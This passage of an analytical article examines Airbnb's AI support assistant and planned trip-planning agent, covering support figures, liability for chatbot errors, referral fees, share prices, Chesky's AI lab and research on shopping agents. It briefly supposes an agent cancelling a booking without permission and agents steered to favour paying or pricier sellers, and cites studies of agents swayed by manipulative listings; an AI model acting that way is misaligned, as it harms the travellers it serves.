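The first figure comes from the American launch, according to CXM's *Airbnb’s AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*. In February 2026, *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets* (Willing, 2026) reported the North American figure and Airbnb's expectation that AI would handle more than 30% of tickets worldwide within a year.

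The assistant probably improved between the second and third quarters, even though its headline figure fell from nearly 45% to about 40%. On its second-quarter call, Airbnb counted only issues "that start with our AI assistant". The third-quarter figure covers all support issues, according to analysts cited by Morningstar, and on that basis the share rose from 33% to about 40%.

If the two second-quarter figures are comparable, the assistant received about 73% of issues, since 45% of 73% is about 33%. The rise to 40% could mean that the assistant became better at solving problems, or only that Airbnb sent it more of them. It would have had to resolve about 55% of the issues it received if it still received 73% of all issues, or receive about 89% of all issues if it still resolved 45% of those it received. The published figures do not show which happened.

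Airbnb's support cost per booking also fell by about 16% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, and by more than 17% in the third, according to Le Monde Informatique. Airbnb attributes the drop partly to the assistant, while the analysts Morningstar cites say AI was largely responsible.

The savings are smaller than the share of issues resolved might suggest. If all issues cost the same and the assistant had resolved 15% of them a year earlier, people would have gone from handling 85 of every 100 issues to 60, cutting the cost of their work by 29%. The actual saving is smaller, probably in part because the assistant handles mostly quick problems and leaves the long ones to people. Running the software also costs money, and support costs may include expenses that AI does not affect.

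The support assistant's record is weak evidence that Airbnb can plan trips. Someone asking for help usually has a specific problem with one booking, such as a wrong date, and Airbnb's rules often determine the answer. Planning a holiday means choosing among thousands of combinations with no single correct result. The support assistant can also pass a difficult case to a person, whereas a planning agent's mistake may go unnoticed until the guests arrive at the wrong house.

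An issue resolved without a human may not have ended well for the guest. Depending on how Airbnb defines "resolved", it might count a guest who gives up and finds the key without help. Willing reports Airbnb's claim that customer satisfaction has risen, but gives no figure. A better measure would be how many guests contact Airbnb again about the same problem within a week.

The support figures show that Airbnb can connect a language model to live bookings and use it on a large scale. The planned agent will need those connections to change and cancel bookings, and the record on these tasks is more encouraging than on choosing a holiday.

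### Who is responsible for a mistake

One of the first disputes over wrong advice from a company's chatbot involved an airline. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's website said it did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

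Moffatt took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that the chatbot was, in effect, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

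The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would fit Airbnb's agent well. If the agent told the six friends that they could cancel the beach house for free, but the host's policy did not allow it, Airbnb would struggle to blame the software. Its position would be even weaker if the agent cancelled the booking without permission, because the guests would have lost the house through Airbnb's action and not just its advice.

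California, where Airbnb has its headquarters, has since ruled out a version of Air Canada's argument. Under a law in effect since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still use other defences, such as that the customer would have suffered the same loss anyway.

In the European Union, combining several services could increase Airbnb's responsibility. Under the Package Travel Directive of 2015, a company that sells at least two kinds of travel service for the same trip in one purchase can count as the organiser of a package. The organiser is responsible for the whole package, even when other companies provide the parts. If Airbnb's agent sold a home stay and a hire car together, Airbnb might have to put things right if the car did not appear. The directive also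 makes companies liable for errors they make while booking a package, but not for the traveller's.

A newer EU law on defective products will help less with ordinary booking mistakes. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the cost of a hotel room booked for the wrong weekend.

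Liability is less clear when a traveller uses a general-purpose agent. Nearly all American states have a law that lets software make a binding contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. If the woman's Dot booked the wrong weekend in Porto, she would probably owe the hotel for the room. Whether she could recover the money from OpenAI would depend on its terms, on consumer law and on whether she had approved the dates. The most useful evidence would be a record of what she asked for and what the Dot showed her before she paid.

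## Who pays, who profits and whose interests the agent serves

Airbnb takes a percentage of every booking. If guests start to reach Airbnb through outside assistants, the makers of those assistants could ask for some of that money, much as Google already charges travel companies for advertisements in its search results.

Suppose a guest books a stay for $1,000 before taxes, and the host pays Airbnb's single fee of 15.5%. Airbnb keeps $155 and the host gets $845. Now suppose the guest came through an outside assistant whose maker charges Airbnb 3% of the booking, a rate invented for this example. The maker gets $30, about a fifth of Airbnb's fee, and Airbnb is left with $125.

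Airbnb introduced the 15.5% rate in October 2025 for hosts who use property management software, and may have changed it since. Many other hosts paid about 3% at the time, while their guests paid a larger fee on top. In the first three quarters of 2026, Airbnb's revenue was about 13% of gross booking value, which includes taxes that Airbnb only passes on, so 15.5% is still a reasonable fee to use in an example.

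Airbnb loses the $30 only if the guest would have come to Airbnb anyway. If the guest would otherwise have booked a hotel elsewhere, Airbnb gains $125. At these rates, Airbnb breaks even on the referrals if about one in five brings a booking it would not otherwise have had.

That may be a harder test for Airbnb than for its rivals. More than 90% of its visitors come to it directly, according to Chuchvalcová's article *Lidé si plánování dovolené užívají, říká šéf Airbnb* on the Czech business site Euro.cz. If these people began to use an assistant out of habit, Airbnb would pay for guests it now gets for free. A travel site that already buys many of its visitors through advertising might only replace one cost with another.

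The total Airbnb would pay depends on how many guests book through an assistant. Guests booked $27.7 billion of stays and other services on Airbnb in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that had come through an assistant charging 3%, Airbnb would have paid $83 million, or 1.7% of the quarter's revenue, which it could easily absorb. But if all of it had, Airbnb would have paid $831 million, equal to 17% of revenue and a third of its adjusted operating profit for the quarter.

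### What the share price shows

On 23 September 2026, Airbnb's shares fell 7.56% to $149.58, although the company had published no news (Ehsan, 2026, *Airbnb Slides to $150*, 24/7 Wall St.). Expedia's shares fell 7.72% and Booking Holdings' fell 5.07%. *Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the falls to Meta's agent Muse, which can book directly with an airline or hotel instead of through a booking company. The selling spread to insurers and telecoms companies. Goldman Sachs's trading desk had warned about businesses that rely on "customer passivity", meaning customers not looking for a better deal.

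The day before the fall, Expedia had announced that its hotels would become available in Muse. The Hotel Blueprint's *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026) reports that Expedia's shares at first held up on that news, and argues that the next day's reaction was larger than the terms of the deal justified. Trade reports say that Expedia remains the seller and customers pay inside Muse, but Expedia has not confirmed this. If they are right, Expedia would still collect a fee, though Meta may want part of it. Ehsan similarly suggests that fees across the industry might shrink without disappearing, and notes that nobody had yet shown a single booking moving from these companies to Muse.

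Moadel and Ehsan expected Airbnb to suffer less than the others because travellers cannot book its homes elsewhere. Ehsan saw no evidence that hosts list their homes widely on other sites. But Chuchvalcová reports that only about half of Airbnb's listings are unique to it. Investors hardly distinguished between the companies that day, and Airbnb's shares fell almost as far as Expedia's.

In November, Airbnb reported third-quarter revenue of $4.87 billion, up 19% from a year earlier, and a 21% rise in gross booking value. *Airbnb Jumps 11% After Hours on Its Fastest Growth* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $170.13 on 5 November, before the results, and rose 11% to $188.84 in trading that evening. Slightly more than half of the recovery from September's $149.58 came before Airbnb released the results, although the summary above the article credits the quarter with erasing weeks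 of fear about AI.

Some of the growth was also weaker than it looked. Excluding exchange-rate changes, revenue rose 16%. The number of nights and seats booked also rose 16%, but Airbnb's finance chief, Ellie Mertz, said the increase would have been about 13% without a feature that lets guests reserve now and pay later. People cancel more readily when they have paid nothing, and the cancellation rate rose from about 16% to roughly 19%. 24/7 Wall St. pointed out that a tax charge had lowered the previous year's profit and did not recur, which made the latest profit look better by comparison.

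None of this is evidence about the planned agent, because guests booked those nights with the old search box and filters. The quarter ended on 30 September, the day Airbnb released AI search and five weeks before it announced the agent.

The quarter's results also do not show that outside agents are harmless to Airbnb. Airbnb was growing quickly, but Dots and Muse could not yet have had much effect. They appeared only in September, and many people had booked their summer trips months earlier. Results from late 2027 will be more useful, especially if Airbnb compares guests who have its agent with similar guests who do not.

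### How Airbnb pays for AI

Because Airbnb rents its models, it pays each time guests use them. As a hypothetical example, if a planning conversation cost Airbnb 50 cents and one in 20 led to a booking, each booking would cost $10 in model fees, out of the $155 that Airbnb earns on a $1,000 stay. Longer reasoning would raise these fees, and people who browse for fun without booking could become expensive. Savings from the support assistant will cover part of this cost.

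A company of Airbnb's size could not afford to build large models. Airbnb generated $4.8 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, in the 12 months before September. Ali reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to invest between $180 billion and $190 billion in 2026, and Microsoft about $190 billion. Airbnb has instead chosen to return cash to shareholders. In November it approved up to $12 billion more in share buybacks, equal to two and a half years of free cash flow at that rate.

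Chesky wants to build models outside Airbnb. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that he was starting an AI lab (Ghaffary, Ludlow and Lung, 2026, *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to start a new AI company*). According to Schaal (2026), in *Airbnb’s Brian Chesky Is Creating an AI Lab*, he was considering focusing the lab on user interaction and design, and did not intend to be its chief executive. Airbnb declined to comment.

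Airbnb disclosed more details in a quarterly filing published with its November results. Dina (2026), in *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%*, reports that Chesky founded and controls the lab. The lab paid Airbnb $7.1 million for some of Airbnb's intellectual property and to cover certain expenses. Under an agreement signed that month, Airbnb may join the lab's future funding rounds and gets a licence to use some of its technology. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's technology chief, also works for the lab and owns a stake in it. Airbnb did not name the lab or say what it is building.

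Reports differ on who is paying for the lab. In June, Ali described a mix of Chesky's own money and outside investors. By November, Chesky had funded the lab alone and planned to continue doing so, according to The Information's *Airbnb Reveals New Details of Chesky’s Secretive AI Startup*. The plan may have changed, or outside investors may come later. The second possibility would fit with Airbnb's right to join the lab's funding rounds, which means little unless the lab holds some.

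Ali objects that the lab contradicts Chesky's promise to investors that Airbnb would not train models. Ali thinks Chesky learned from Meta's costly investment in virtual worlds that it is safer to make an unpopular bet where stock market investors cannot see it. Schaal asks whether the lab is an admission that Airbnb's own AI work has not been good enough.

A more practical objection is that Chesky and Al-Dahle have divided interests. If an engineer thinks of a better way to show six friends a choice of houses, both the lab and Airbnb could use it. Chesky controls the lab but shares ownership of Airbnb with many other investors, so he could gain more if the idea went to the lab. The overlap is greater because the lab is reportedly interested in user interaction, and Airbnb also hopes to stand out through its interface. Al-Dahle's time is also limited, and Airbnb needs him to deliver an agent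 by June.

Airbnb answers in the filing, as quoted by Dina, that the two men's roles at the lab "do not change their duties and responsibilities to Airbnb". A special committee of independent directors approved the agreement under the company's policy on related-party transactions (deals between a company and the people who run it). That approval is a real safeguard for the terms of the deal, but it is less useful for the many small decisions about where ideas and working hours go, which no committee is likely to see.

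The arrangement could still suit Airbnb's shareholders. If the lab fails, they lose nothing directly, and Airbnb keeps the $7.1 million, about what it earned every three hours in the third quarter. If the lab succeeds, Airbnb can use some of its technology and buy a stake, though probably at a higher price than a founder paid. But if Airbnb invests, its money will go into building models. A large investment or a costly new licence would be more concerning than the November payment.

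### What each kind of agent would earn from a choice

Airbnb's 15.5% fee gives it a reason to recommend Airbnb homes, especially expensive ones. Over four nights, Airbnb would earn €217 from the three-bedroom flat in Valencia at €350 a night, and €298 from the beach house at €480 a night. It would make €81 more if the six friends chose the house, even if the flat suited them better.

The agent may still not push the house, because friends who feel overcharged may never come back, and Airbnb would lose the fees on all their later holidays. But if Airbnb's engineers adjust the agent to bring in more revenue per conversation, it could come to favour expensive homes even though nobody intended it to.

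Sponsored listings, whose owners pay for a better position, would add a more obvious conflict of interest. Chesky told analysts early in 2026 that Airbnb would eventually consider them as part of its AI search. A guest can scroll past a sponsored home in a list of 40. If an agent recommends only three homes, each position has far more influence on what the guest books, so Airbnb could charge more for it and the guest would have fewer chances to notice a better home.

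A general-purpose agent has no homes of its own to favour, but its maker may earn more from some sellers than from others. In the Porto example, the assistant found a hotel for $680 and an Airbnb flat for $710. The hotel was the better offer, but if Airbnb paid a 3% referral fee and the hotel paid none, the assistant's maker would earn about $21 from the flat and nothing from the hotel.

Subscriptions reduce this temptation. Someone who pays $20 a month for a Dot brings OpenAI $240 a year, so OpenAI would be foolish to lose her over a $21 fee. Users of a free agent have less of this protection. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and may want Muse to earn money in a similar way.

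OpenAI's Instant Checkout shows how hard it can be to keep payments from affecting rankings. Sellers paid OpenAI a small fee on each purchase, and OpenAI promised that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, but it also gave an advantage to sellers who had agreed to pay.

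### Experiments with agents that shop

Even an agent whose maker takes no money from sellers can choose badly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test what influences an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick one for a typical customer. The researchers tested eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with about 500 versions of the page for each. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

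They described the results with a standard model of choice. Each product has a score, U, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and so on. The probability that the agent picks product j is then:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

A product's chances of being picked therefore also depend on its rivals. The table shows what would happen to a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The figures in the last row follow from the paper's estimates but are not in the paper itself.

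| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label, same position | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label and a move from the bottom row to the top | About 25% | About 20% | About 11% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label. But sellers buy sponsorship for the position, and the last row shows that position can matter much more than the label. With two of the three models, a seller who paid to move up would at least double its chances of being chosen, despite the label.

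GPT-4.1 strongly preferred products in the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred those in the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, and it remained when they received the products as a ranked list of data instead of a page. An agent protocol would therefore not remove the problem, because whoever decides the order of the results, whether Airbnb or an assistant's maker, would still influence the choice.

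Telling the agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's own recommendation. The woman going to Porto could therefore protect herself a little by telling her assistant what she cares about, instead of asking for "a good hotel".

Sellers can also word their listings to appeal to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. Customers gained at most a clearer description, since the product itself had not changed.

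A dishonest seller could go further and describe a noisy flat as peaceful. Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). They included attempts at manipulation and found weaknesses across the models. Airbnb has some advantage because it can check a host's claims against reviews, complaints and refunds, while an outside agent may see only the reviews.

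Bansal and colleagues also found that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A developer could reduce this tendency by making the agent wait for several offers before comparing them. The agents came close to the best possible results only when the search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew, which is discouraging for a city with thousands of homes.

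These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may have different biases. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to one Gemini model switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The experiments also had no human shoppers for comparison, and people favour the top of a page too. Choosing toothpaste from eight pictures is also far simpler than choosing a home for six people. The experiments suggest that small details of presentation can change what an agent buys, but they don't predict how Airbnb's agent will behave.

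### What could change for hosts

Airbnb could pass the cost of referrals on to hosts. To recover the $30 referral charge on a $1,000 stay, it could raise its fee from 15.5% to 18.5%. A host who still wanted to receive $845 would have to charge $1,037. The guest would then be paying for the assistant, although it wouldn't appear on the bill, and some guests would choose a cheaper home instead.

An agent could also make small differences between homes more important. A host in Valencia, for example, might have 20 reviews and an average rating of 4.9. If one guest left three stars and complained about the rain, the average would fall to 4.81. A person who read the review might discount the rating. But if an agent treated homes as the models in the experiment treated household goods, a fall of 0.1 would cut the home's chance of selection from 10% to about 5% or 6%.

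New hosts could have an even harder time. On the same assumption, the agent would be three to eight times as likely to choose a home with 160 reviews as an otherwise identical home with 10. The new host would then get fewer guests, and so fewer new reviews. Allouah and colleagues found that agents sometimes concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought others. Airbnb could reserve some of the agent's recommendations for new homes, but that would send some guests to homes with fewer reviews.

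Large businesses may have an advantage over people who rent out one home because they can reply faster. Suppose the six friends' agent asks three hosts whether they will accept a late arrival. A company with 200 flats uses software to reply within seconds, while a retired teacher who rents out her upstairs floor replies after lunch. If the agent takes the first suitable answer, the teacher loses the booking even if her home is better.

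The agent could also push prices down. In the shopping experiment, a 10% price cut would have led agents to choose a product about 18% to 26% more often, similar to how people respond. A single host could earn more by cutting the price. But if every host in the city did the same, perhaps on the advice of Airbnb's new pricing tool, none would gain an advantage and all would earn less per night. Airbnb's fee would shrink with their prices, so the company has some reason to prevent this.

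Some hosts would do better with the agent. The owner of an unusual house that fits no search filter, such as a converted mill with room for a piano, might reach the few guests who want such a place. Airbnb's software now writes short descriptions for the search results, which helps owners who write badly. But the agent or the guest may read Airbnb's description instead of one the host has carefully written.

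Hosts will probably also study how to earn Airbnb's approval. In the experiment, the shop's "Overall Pick" label roughly doubled the chance that GPT-4.1 would choose a product, and it had an even larger effect on the other two models. Airbnb has a similar label, "Guest favourite", for homes with good ratings and few problems. If agents give it as much weight, Airbnb's rules for awarding it could affect a host's income more than the photos.

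### Must an agent reveal who paid?

Since 2022, the European Union has required companies that show consumers search results to clearly disclose any advertisement or payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The payment can be indirect, so a higher commission that a host accepted in return for a better position would count. Airbnb's ordinary fee would not, because hosts pay it wherever they appear in the results.

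The ban is easy to apply to Airbnb's AI search, where a guest makes a request and sees a list, but harder to apply to an agent. If the woman's assistant compared 60 hotels and showed her only one, a court would have to decide whether that recommendation was a search result. Even if it was not, the EU's general rules against misleading consumers might apply, because most people would want to know that the hotel had paid.

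In the United States, the main rule is a general ban on deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, told search companies in a 2013 letter that they should clearly distinguish paid results from others. It added that results read aloud need a disclosure that people can hear and understand. By the same reasoning, an agent that recommends a sponsored home should identify it as sponsored when it does so, not only in its terms of service.

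These rules do little about an agent that favors its own company's inventory. Nobody pays Airbnb to leave out a cheaper hotel that it does not list, so there is no payment to disclose. Most guests will understand that Airbnb's agent offers what Airbnb sells, but they may forget this once the agent plans their whole trip and recommends a car, a chef and a restaurant as well.

Disclosure also cannot reveal a bias the company has not noticed. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or outside testers publish profiles of how each agent responds to price, ratings, position and labels. For Airbnb's agent, a tester could send the same request hundreds of times, changing only which homes are sponsored or how much they cost, and count how often the agent suggests each home. Airbnb could run this test before the launch, but outsiders would need its permission or many accounts.
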